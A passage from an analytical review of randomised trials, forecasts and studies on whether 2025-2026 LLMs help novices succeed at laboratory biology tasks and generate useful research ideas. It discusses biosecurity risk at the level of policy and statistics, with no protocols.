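Hong and colleagues also checked whether some people gained more than others from an LLM, but only for cell culture, where enough people succeeded to compare them. Earlier experience of biology made almost no difference to success (odds ratio 1.02), and they found no sign that it changed the benefit of an LLM. A biology student might still gain more than a film graduate, because all the participants had little experience and the estimate is imprecise. The odds of success nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in score on a test of non-verbal reasoning. Participants who took the test averaged about 115, compared with a typical population score of 100, so less able novices would probably have found the work even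 harder.

Task completion is a crude measure of progress because it counts someone who fails at the last step the same as someone who fails at the first. The researchers therefore defined a milestone for each task before the trial began. In cell culture, 75% of the LLM group reached the milestone, compared with 65% of the internet-only group. The figures were 29% and 24% for cloning, and 18% and 9% for RNA measurement. In virus production, 13% of each group reached it. None of these differences is statistically significant.

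In a further exploratory analysis, the researchers divided the four main tasks into smaller steps, from starting a task to completing it. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, all but the last step of the cloning task. (The figure in Active Site's summary is 16 of 17.) Such a lead could arise by chance much more easily than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because the steps depend on one another. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has passed the first three, so a group in which a few more people got started can stay ahead for the rest of the task.

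A better measure takes the order of the steps into account. Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how far each person got, which gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people progress further. This is decent evidence that LLMs help somewhat. It is less clear how much that help matters, because the early steps are starting the work and requesting supplies, and someone can do both and still be far from success.

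### The pooled estimate

Because so few people completed some of the tasks, the researchers also combined all five in one model, which they had not planned to do before the trial. The model is Bayesian, meaning it starts from broad assumptions about what effects are plausible and updates them with the data. Its estimate for each task also draws on the results of the others, so a poor result on one task is attributed partly to chance if LLMs helped with the rest. The model also allows for some people being better at all the tasks.

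For a "typical" task of this kind, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5% probability that LLMs help. The researchers' three other models gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

This interval happens to have the same upper end as the main result, 2.62, but the two measure different things. The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is for completing all three core tasks and is based on the nine participants who did so. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is for succeeding at a new task that nobody in the trial attempted, and is based on all participants' results in all five tasks.

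The two intervals also mean different things. The first is a confidence interval, which comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated trials. The second is a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the value if the model and its starting assumptions are right. For the core sequence, the model's estimate is 1.32, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is higher than the measured 0.79 because the model includes the LLM group's better results elsewhere.

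Hong and colleagues conclude that the average benefit per task was probably modest, and that an effect greater than 2.6-fold is unlikely. This is a fair reading for mid-2025 models, but the effect on a project with many tasks could be larger than the effect on one. If LLMs multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent stages, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple ($1.42^3 \approx 2.9$). The gains did not compound that way in this trial, partly because the LLM group did slightly worse at cloning.

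The tasks were also easier than a real project in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one workflow. They were harder in other ways, because someone working independently could take longer than eight weeks, read in the evenings and ask a friend for help.

### The Los Alamos pilot

The result of the pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory is in the same direction as the pooled estimate, but the pilot is far too small to add much evidence. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees to carry out a common three-day laboratory procedure with harmless materials. Five had only the internet. The other five also had ChatGPT with o1, an OpenAI model that was already old when the paper appeared.

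On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without. Most of the failures came on the second day. Those who failed could try again, and after two attempts, four people with ChatGPT and three without had finished. A laboratory analysis then confirmed that three people with ChatGPT and two without had made the intended product.

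Suppose that four of the ten people would have succeeded on the first attempt whichever group they were in. Random assignment would then put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time:

$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}\binom{5}{1}+\binom{5}{4}\binom{5}{0}}{\binom{10}{4}} = \frac{50+5}{210} \approx 0.26$$

An expert also gave brief help to anyone who got stuck. This may have narrowed the gap after the second attempt, because the internet-only group was no longer limited to the internet.

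The pilot is more useful for what the observers saw. In an earlier version, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak. The researchers had expected this to suit beginners, but people found it distracting and mostly used text instead. The model also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. *Press the Red Button, Dave* points out that a confident mistake of this kind can waste hours in a laboratory and may lead a beginner to improvise unsafely. The switch to o1 seemed to solve the problem, but people then complained that the answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work.

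Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because fewer people in the AI group then need to finish for the result to be significant. In the Active Site trial, five people in the internet-only group finished, so the LLM group needed about 13 finishers for a significant result. It would have needed only five if nobody in the internet-only group had finished. But a task can be too hard for everybody, in which case researchers learn little from the final outcome. To guard against this, Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest dividing the work into parts that people can attempt even if they failed the part before, so that every participant provides some information about every part.

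They also argue that such studies should drop significance tests, because people and settings vary too much, and instead describe in detail how novices use the assistant. This goes too far, because a large trial needs both kinds of evidence. Nobody could have learned about the red button from a success rate, but watching ten people can't show whether three successes against one is more than luck. The Active Site researchers also kept records of chats, searches and notebooks.

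### What forecasters expected

Before the results of the Active Site trial were available, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median forecast was 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the LLM group. The actual results were 6.6% for the internet-only group and 5.2% for the LLM group.

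The superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% success without LLMs and 16% with them. The virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. These differences are uncertain because the groups were small. The virologists mainly overestimated what a beginner can do in eight weeks with any kind of help, perhaps because experts forget how hard their routine work once was. They expected LLMs to multiply the success rate by about 1.3, close to the trial's later model-based estimate for the core sequence, while the superforecasters expected LLMs to double it.

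The institute also asked the forecasters for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half of estimates running from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, after learning the trial's result, 65 of them answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

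They then imagined a repeat of the trial with 2026 models in which 25% of the LLM group succeeded and only 5% of the internet-only group. On that assumption, the median chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory thus roughly doubled the estimated risk. One simple way to get those numbers is to suppose that a third of the original risk grows in proportion to novices' success and that the rest doesn't change:

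$$0.3\% \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3} + 5 \times \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 0.7\%$$

It makes sense that the risk would rise less than novices' skill, though the forecasters may not have reasoned this way. Some outbreaks would come from laboratory accidents or trained people, and a novice who can do the core tasks still needs other things, including intent to cause harm.

These are opinions about rare events, and nobody can check them for years, but they show that informed people treat the trial as relevant to public safety and that a null result reassured them only slightly. The second round of estimates was much less spread out than the first, which Parry and colleagues see as growing consensus. However, the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's result, and people often move towards the group whether or not it is right.

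### Repeating the trial

The Active Site trial used models from 2025, so its results become a poorer guide to current models with each new generation. In a post for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, one of the people who ran the trial notes that companies released four leading models during it. A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, too little time for an eight-week trial.

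He proposes running a large trial about every six months and using benchmarks to check individual models in between. This would show how far a given benchmark score translates into laboratory success. The Los Alamos researchers similarly suggest using a large trial to find where an assistant helps, then building cheaper tests around those points. METR's version requires that the company be able to tighten its safeguards if a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than people thought. That is possible for a model that people reach through the company's own service, but not for one they have already downloaded. The post also urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good filters take months to build.

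Money seems to be a smaller obstacle than one might expect. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, while the post estimates that two benchmarks, the VCT and LAB-Bench, cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Staff are harder to find, since the trial took four people more than a year. Trials with experts would be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

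As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. In September, Chan and colleagues still described the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis, attributes part of the weak result to wrong advice from the 2025 models. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials with newer models could find more uplift.

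The forecasters expected less of the models. After seeing the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of the LLM group would succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If they are right, another trial of the same size would probably find no significant difference either. With five finishers in the internet-only group, about 17% of the LLM group would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant.

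## Why the help did not carry over to the laboratory

Whether newer models would do better in a repeat of the trial depends on why the 2025 models helped so little. Novices may have lacked tacit knowledge that no written answer could give them. The models may have given them wrong advice. Or the models may have been capable of good advice, but novices didn't know how to get it. All three problems probably contributed. The evidence for wrong advice is the most concrete, though the best of it comes from a single task.

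### Judgement, bodily skill and what a team knows

Some tacit knowledge is much easier to learn than the rest. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), a SecureBio post from October, uses a standard division into three kinds. "Weak" tacit knowledge is judgement that an expert could write down but usually doesn't. For example, a baker knows that dough is ready when a dent in it springs back slowly. She could tell an apprentice this in one sentence, but many recipes leave it out. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as stretching a balloon over a wet bottle neck without tearing it. "Communal" tacit knowledge is spread across people who work together. One person in a bakery may understand the oven and another the flour, and neither could run the bakery alone.

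An assistant should be able to supply some of the judgement that written protocols leave out. A tip missing from a protocol may still appear in a forum post that the model was trained on. An assistant can also describe a manual technique, but the novice still has to practise it. It may partly replace a team because it can provide some information about both equipment and materials, though it has never used the equipment in that particular laboratory.

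The best-known argument that tacit knowledge is a lasting barrier draws on the history of weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) concludes that state and terrorist programmes were slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely produced the expected results, however much was spent. In an earlier article with the same title, she attributed much of this to how the programmes were organised and managed, and to their social setting. She found the same constraints in small and large programmes. Secrecy made these constraints worse because it restricts how knowledge spreads. According to a summary by her employer, George Mason University (2024), she thinks AI doesn't remove the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve.

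This history is good evidence that money and documents don't make up for missing know-how. It is weaker evidence about LLMs, which didn't exist at the time. Unlike reports, an LLM can answer questions at any hour, and none of those programmes had an adviser that could.

Jia and colleagues reply that critics treat all tacit knowledge as one barrier, which makes the easy parts look harder than they are. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole protocol in the right order and on time, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to different conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years, usually with access to a mentor.

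As evidence that the basics can be learned, they point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter an international engineering biology competition. But most of those people presumably had teachers, so the numbers show only that basic skills can be taught, not that people can learn them alone.

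The trial by Hong and colleagues is better evidence on that point, because staff taught participants only safety and how to use LLMs. Half of the internet-only group passed the liquid-handling test within about three days, and half of the LLM group within about two. Participants typically made eight attempts without LLMs and five with them. These times are shorter than Jia and colleagues' estimate for people learning without supervision, though they cover only one technique. More than half of the internet-only group also managed cell culture without a mentor.

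Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further than SecureBio, arguing that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. One of their case studies is a man who carried out complex chemical syntheses. His case shows that such people can exist, but it is weak evidence of how common they are, because people who try something similar and give up seldom become case studies. The case also comes from chemistry, and living cells are less predictable.

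The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Ouagrham-Gormley writes mainly about organisations working on long projects, while Jia and colleagues write about individuals learning standard techniques. Both think that expert judgement develops slowly and that people learn much of it from other experts. The trial can't settle their remaining disagreement, because participants worked alone on set tasks for eight weeks, without a team's shared knowledge.

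### What a lack of skill can explain

Neither group had a mentor, so a lack of hands-on skill would lower success in both. That could explain why so few people finished, but it explains less well why LLMs made so little difference.

Suppose 60 of 100 pupils with an assistant work out how to inflate the balloon, compared with 30 of 100 without one, and that half of those who know the method can carry it out. Then 30 pupils succeed with the assistant and 15 without. Clumsiness has halved the gap from 30 percentage points to 15, but the risk ratio is still 2. More generally, let $k$ be the share of people who work out what to do and $h$ the share of those people who can then do it. If $h$ is the same in both groups, it cancels:

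$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{k_A \times h}{k_I \times h} = \frac{k_A}{k_I}$$

In the desk study by Zhang and colleagues, LLMs more than tripled novices' accuracy. If LLMs had also tripled the share of novices with a workable plan in the laboratory, and a lack of skill had held back both groups equally, the LLM group should have succeeded at the core tasks about three times as often as the group without LLMs. The measured ratio was 0.79, and even the upper end of its interval was only 2.62.

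However, the share $h$ may differ between the groups. An assistant might help weaker people get as far as the bench, where they then fail, which would lower the ratio. This would fit the exploratory finding that the LLM group was ahead at nearly every intermediate step but not in finishing the core sequence.

The results for individual tasks fit an explanation based on hands-on skill less well. LLMs came closest to a clear benefit in cell culture, even though that task depends heavily on clean handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, where text should help little. In molecular cloning, which includes decisions that people can make entirely at a computer, the LLM group did slightly worse than the internet-only group. The intervals for the two tasks overlap a good deal, so this is only weak evidence that the problem lay in the advice.

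The participants' chats are consistent with this. Hong and colleagues found that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but frequently gave wrong answers about cloning. The LLM group made its first request for cloning materials sooner than the internet-only group, but was no more likely to request the right ones.

### Wrong advice

Joe Torres, one of the scientists who ran the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND quantified part of the problem by using the trial's records and chats to follow the 77 people in the LLM group through the cloning task. Before any laboratory work, a participant had to make a choice that needed only a computer and then pick a method that would work with that choice.

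| Stage of the cloning task | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the LLM group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Chose correctly at the computational step | 33 | 55% |
| Also chose a workable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that 27 people had used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more had used the right ones with a method that couldn't work. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people as having requested the correct materials, which suggested that nearly everyone had worked out what to do but failed to carry it out in the laboratory. But many of the 56 had requested several options, with the correct ones among them, so their requests didn't show that they knew which to use.

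This changes the estimate of how hard the hands-on part was:

$$\frac{12}{56} \approx 21\% \qquad\qquad \frac{12}{29} \approx 41\%$$

About one in five people with a sound plan could carry it out on the original count, compared with two in five on the new count. With only 29 people, the 95% confidence interval for the new figure is wide, from roughly 26% to 59%, but even its lower end is above the original figure.

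Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate at the hands-on step could be "as high as" 41%, and they are right to be cautious, because people who chose well may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory. If none of the other 31 people who requested materials would have succeeded even with the right choices, the overall rate would be 12 in 60, or 20%. If those 31 had done as well as the 29 who chose well, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded. Perfect choices might therefore have added between zero and about 13 successes. The internet-only group had 14 successes, so the upper end of that range would have turned a slight deficit into a substantial lead.

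The table also shows that skill mattered. Of the 65 people who didn't succeed, 17 never requested materials (some of them had left the trial), 31 used the wrong materials or method, and 17 failed although their choices could have worked. Wrong choices accounted for the most failures, but well over half of the people who chose correctly still failed at the bench.

The notebooks record what a participant used, so a wrong choice doesn't prove that a model gave wrong advice. She may have misread or ignored a correct answer. Wrong advice is the likelier cause in many cases, since Rodriguez and colleagues often found it in the chats. But they also found that the 2025 models performed much worse on poorly written questions, so some of the wrong answers depended on how the participants asked.

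Wrong advice does more damage when the person receiving it can't recognise it. Ouagrham-Gormley told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help won't know when the help is bad. Unlike a written test, an experiment can show a novice that something has gone wrong, because she can see it fail. But the failure doesn't reveal whether the plan was wrong or she carried it out badly. A beginner who blames her technique may repeat an unworkable plan more and more carefully, and an assistant that states its first answer confidently may encourage her to.

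According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made. Torres told Hindustan Times that newer models seem less prone to such plausible-sounding errors. Both claims are about the models' advice, and nobody has yet shown that better advice produces better results in a laboratory. Active Site planned a second trial for later in 2026, which could test this directly.

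The reanalysis also covers only one step of one task. Participants could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cloning, so cloning mistakes can't explain why only 14 of the 77 people with LLMs produced the virus. Mak co-wrote both the reanalysis and SecureBio's post on tacit knowledge, so the two are not independent judgements. This overlap is less of a concern for the counts than for the interpretation, because the counts come from notebooks that other researchers could check.

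### How participants used the assistants

People in the LLM group used the models often, averaging 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes of a four-hour session. They spent more time with LLMs than with any single website and searched the internet less than the other group did. But use varied widely, and over the whole trial the text that the models produced for each person ranged from almost nothing to about 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words).

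Heavier use did not predict success. Hong and colleagues could test this only for cell culture, where the odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of extra use, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73. That interval includes both a considerable benefit and a moderate harm. The comparison is also hard to interpret because people chose how much to use the models. Those who succeeded early had little left to ask, while those who kept failing may have sent many more messages. Heavy use could therefore help each person and still show no link with success.

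Pictures could have been especially useful, because a photograph can show details that a novice fails to notice. About 40% of the LLM group never uploaded one, though this may be a slight overestimate because the count excludes images sent to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all use. Participants who uploaded more pictures didn't do better at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52).

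When the researchers asked what had helped, both groups named YouTube most often, and the LLM group named it more than any single model. This doesn't prove that video beat LLMs as a whole, because participants had several assistants to choose from and those who liked assistants may have named different ones. But the result makes sense for a physical skill, because a film of someone's hands shows the angle, speed and pressure all at once, while a written description has to cover them one by one. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may need tools that demonstrate as well as explain, such as augmented reality, which overlays guidance on what the user sees.

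In the internet-only group, people who searched YouTube more were somewhat more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.62, with an interval from 0.99 to 2.67). In the LLM group there was almost no such link (odds ratio 1.08). Assistants may have replaced some of what the videos taught, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with LLMs came to see them as less helpful, while participants without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so general discouragement is unlikely to explain the difference. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models failed to meet practical needs.

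That is probably part of the explanation, but people are also poor judges of help when they can't see how they would have done without it. The LLM group learned cell culture faster and in fewer attempts, but its members had no way of knowing this, while they did see the LLM's wrong answers. The internet-only group saw only its own difficulties and could imagine that an assistant would have solved them all.

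### Was the problem the novices or the models?

In a post on the METR website (2026), one of the trial's senior authors explains that such trials measure what a model can do combined with how well people can use it. He thinks many participants may have been slow to learn, and that other developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Either would mean that the trial underestimated what people could eventually achieve with the same models.

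The desk study offers some support for this, since models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. A randomised trial in medicine, described by the Oxford Internet Institute, is a partial parallel. Nearly 1,300 people online read about a patient and had to identify the condition and decide what to do, using either an LLM or their usual sources. The institute's announcement quotes a warning that asking an LLM about symptoms can lead to wrong diagnoses and missed emergencies. The trial involved no manual work, so a lack of manual skill can't explain such errors.

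Poor use of the models can't easily explain why the laboratory results were so much weaker than the desk results. Novices in the desk study also used the models imperfectly, yet they gained a great deal. In the laboratory, participants who reported more experience with LLMs were no more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.05) and showed no sign of gaining more from an assistant. All participants had also received four hours of training. This evidence counts against the idea that a little more familiarity would have changed the outcome, although self-reported experience is a crude measure of skill.

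A more likely explanation is that using a model well is harder in a laboratory. In the desk study, an expert had written each question and included the facts that mattered. In the laboratory, a participant had to notice that she faced a decision, gather the relevant information and explain it to the model. If she left something out, even a capable model might have answered the wrong question. Bad answers are therefore partly a result of bad questions, and a model that prompts users for missing information, or answers well without it, would reduce both.

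Researchers could separate the explanations by giving novices different kinds of help. If some received a correct protocol and the right materials for a harmless task, their success rate would measure the hands-on barrier alone. If others received the same models but much more training in how to use them, any improvement would show how much help users had failed to get from the models. Hong and colleagues recommend stronger and more frequent training, but training everyone would again mix its effect with that of a newer model. It would be better to assign participants at random to old or new models, then randomly assign training within each group.

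Such a trial might also show which people to worry about. Torres told Hindustan Times that the field lacks good data on whether assistants give the most help to people with laboratory experience or to people who are very good at working with AI. If skill with AI matters more, a trial of ordinary beginners with a few hours of training could miss most of the effect.

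## Whether assistants supply ideas a novice would not have had

In every experiment so far, the researchers chose the novices' goals, but an assistant might also give a novice an idea she would not have had herself. Models can produce ideas that experts rate as new, but in the one large study that put such ideas into practice, the ideas' ratings fell sharply. Models also seem to be worse at choosing between ideas than at producing them, which matters most to people who can't choose well themselves. Nearly all of this evidence comes from trained researchers.

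### Four kinds of creative help

Suppose the pupil with the yeast wants to know whether honey works as well as sugar. An assistant might recall a little-known fact, such as that winemakers can track fermentation by weighing the vessel as gas escapes. It might combine two familiar things, by suggesting that she put the open bottle on a kitchen scale and film the display overnight. It might propose a testable hypothesis: honey contains little besides sugar, so the yeast runs short of other nutrients, and adding them should speed up fermentation.

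Or it might help her choose an experiment. If the honey bottle gives off hardly any gas, the yeast may be old, the mixture too sweet or the nutrients too few. She has time for one more experiment before Friday, and a bottle of sugar water with the same yeast is a good choice because it shows whether to suspect the yeast or the honey.

Recalling an obscure fact takes exposure to a wide range of text, which an LLM has. Choosing an experiment takes a sense of what each option costs and which result would change the experimenter's mind. A model could therefore be excellent at recalling facts but poor at choosing experiments.

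Originality matters less to a novice than to a scientist, who gets credit only for ideas that are new to everyone. A novice benefits from a useful idea even if every expert already knows it, so tests of whether models are original can understate what they offer a beginner.

### How experts rated machine-generated ideas

The most careful comparison of ideas from models and people comes from AI research. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the field that works on LLMs. Forty-nine of them each had ten days to write a research proposal on one of seven topics, for $300 and a chance at a $1,000 bonus.

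The researchers who wrote proposals competed against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each topic, the agent looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, discarded the repeats and ranked the rest. An LLM then rewrote all the proposals in the same style so that the writing wouldn't reveal their source. Seventy-nine researchers, some of whom had also written proposals, reviewed them without knowing which came from the agent.

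The reviewers gave the agent's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the experts' ideas, a statistically significant difference. They rated the agent's ideas slightly less feasible (6.34 against 6.61), but chance could explain that gap. The overall scores were nearly the same, at 4.85 for the agent's ideas and 4.68 for the experts'.

The experts probably didn't submit their best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. Only about 200 of the agent's 4,000 ideas on a topic were distinct, so someone who keeps asking a model like this for more ideas will mostly get repeats.

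### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, 19 from experts and 24 from the agent. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and could change details of the experiment but not the core method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing whose idea each had been.

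| Average score out of 10 | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further than the experts' on all four scores, but it is less certain that they ended up worse. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the final differences was statistically significant. Some were significant when they counted every review separately, but four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence.

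The comments suggest that the scores fell partly because reviewers of a proposal often assumed the method would work, while reviewers of a finished project could see whether it had. Reviewers of finished projects also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which almost no one reviewing the proposals had mentioned. Some of the AI ideas were also too ambitious. Six called for people to rate the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

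For most measures, the first round of scores correlated only weakly with the second, and the AI ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to excite them less than others once they had been carried out. So even experts find it hard to tell from a description which ideas will work.

The model in these studies is now more than two years old, so the scores provide little evidence about the ideas of current models. More recently, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the whole range of a model's ideas with the range in published papers, a natural comparison after 4,000 ideas shrank to 200. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) maps how research projects develop and notes that the follow-up left open the problem of using experimental results to improve later ideas. This is harder in biology, where an experiment can take weeks, than in research on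 LLMs, where many ideas can be tested with only a computer.

### AI co-scientists in biology

Companies now sell research assistants that search the literature, analyse data and suggest hypotheses. Scripps News lists Anthropic's Claude Science, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, Microsoft's Quine and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, all of which are made for trained scientists.

Early papers on such systems reported hypotheses that held up in the laboratory. But Si and colleagues point out that those papers tested only one or two ideas each, which is too few to show how often the ideas are good. If a paper tests two ideas and both succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate still runs from about 16% to 100%.

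*A Research Agent for All Biology* describes Biomni, a system from Stanford and several partners that gives an agent built on Claude 4 Sonnet a large collection of biological software and databases. Anthropic reports that Biomni finished one analysis in 35 minutes that would take an expert an estimated three weeks. In another, it examined gene activity in more than 336,000 cells, confirmed known relationships, and linked some proteins that switch genes on and off to human development for the first time.

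A new link in a dataset is a hypothesis that someone still has to test. Biomni includes checks for when Claude makes mistakes. Where Claude does a task poorly, experts can write down their own method for it to follow, but a novice has no such method.

### The enzyme finding and the dispute over it

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* made the stronger claim that Claude had discovered something new "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked it to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) reports that about 950 agents worked through more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20.

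One agent found a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the gene for one of the enzymes. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic's scientists then confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

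Scientists already knew of the enzyme, so the claimed discovery was the repeats and a neighbouring protein. Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same system for four years and found both parts more than a year earlier. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team hadn't published this work, but had shared drafts and data with Claude while using it for writing and coding.

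Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work. Mestre told CNN he couldn't show that it had. He now thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

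His view has some support. The Irish Times quotes another scientist, Seth Shipman, as saying that many people in the field knew about these systems, and reports that Anthropic's team gave the agents five example enzymes to start from. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that experts had guided the agents, and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists. But Gustavo Sudre of King's College London called it "a real shift" that a model given a broad instruction had used its own judgement about what was interesting.

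For a novice, it matters less who found the repeats first than who recognised their value. The agents searched more data than a person could read, found an odd pattern and cut thousands of candidates to 20. But experts asked the question, chose which report to test in the laboratory and did the experiments. A novice given the same 20 reports might not have known which one to follow up, or how.

### Choosing the next experiment

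LabBench tests that choice directly. Reilly and colleagues, from the company Gamow Labs, took 20 decisions from real records in drug discovery and the study of genes. For each decision, an agent receives the data the laboratory had at the time, but not the laboratory's interpretation, and must commit to a next step. It gets one mark for each criterion it meets, out of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

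GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria (95% interval 34 to 48) and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Three other agents scored between 18% and 30%. Across all five, the agents met 47% of the criteria for identifying something, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. Thirteen criteria concerned which experiment should come first, and no agent met any of them.

In one task, a drug compound had triggered a signal inside cells, but nobody had tested whether the signal caused the compound's effect or merely accompanied it. Four of the five agents designed the experiment that would settle this but ranked it second because they didn't recognise how important it was.

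Reilly and colleagues took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a sentence to each task that pointed GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had. GPT-6 Astra then got all five right. In the drug task, the added sentence was an instruction to prioritize whichever experiment could distinguish a cause from a bystander, and the model's score rose from 20% to 75%. This suggests that the model had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it, although each hint came from someone who already knew the answer.

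Each agent tried each task only once, and Gamow Labs had reworked tasks that a model could solve too easily, which lowers the scores. The marking treats the laboratory's decision as correct, though another might have worked as well. The company also offers to produce such tasks for others, so it has an interest in showing that models need them. These problems affect both kinds of criteria, so the gap between the scores for identifying and choosing is probably more reliable than the overall score.

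### Why an expert can do more with a list of ideas

Suppose an assistant makes 20 suggestions for fixing a loaf that won't rise, and two of them would work. A beginner who picks one at random has a 10% chance of success.

Better judgement raises that figure. Let $s$ be the chance that a person approves of a sound suggestion, and $f$ the chance that she approves of an unsound one. If she takes a suggestion at random and approves of it, the chance that it is sound is

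$$\frac{2s}{2s+18f}$$

For someone who can't tell good suggestions from bad, $s$ and $f$ are equal, and the chance that a suggestion they approve is sound stays at 10%. For someone who approves 80% of the sound suggestions and 20% of the unsound ones, the chance rises to about 31%. For a good baker who approves 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones from the same list, it is about 67%.

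Most of the improvement comes from rejecting bad ideas. Suppose one suggestion in ten is sound, and a person accepts 80% of the sound suggestions and 20% of the unsound ones. About 31% of the suggestions she accepts will be sound. If she learned to recognise every sound suggestion, that share would rise only to 36%. If she instead learned to reject all but 5% of the unsound ones, it would rise to 64%. Much of what an expert adds is therefore knowing what won't work, which people often learn from failed experiments.

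A beginner can make up for poor judgement by testing every suggestion. If she worked through the list in random order, she would need seven attempts on average to reach the first sound one. In baking, that would take a manageable week, but if each attempt took three weeks, it would take five months. She may also carry out a sound suggestion badly, as many people did in the cloning task of the Active Site trial, and wrongly reject it.

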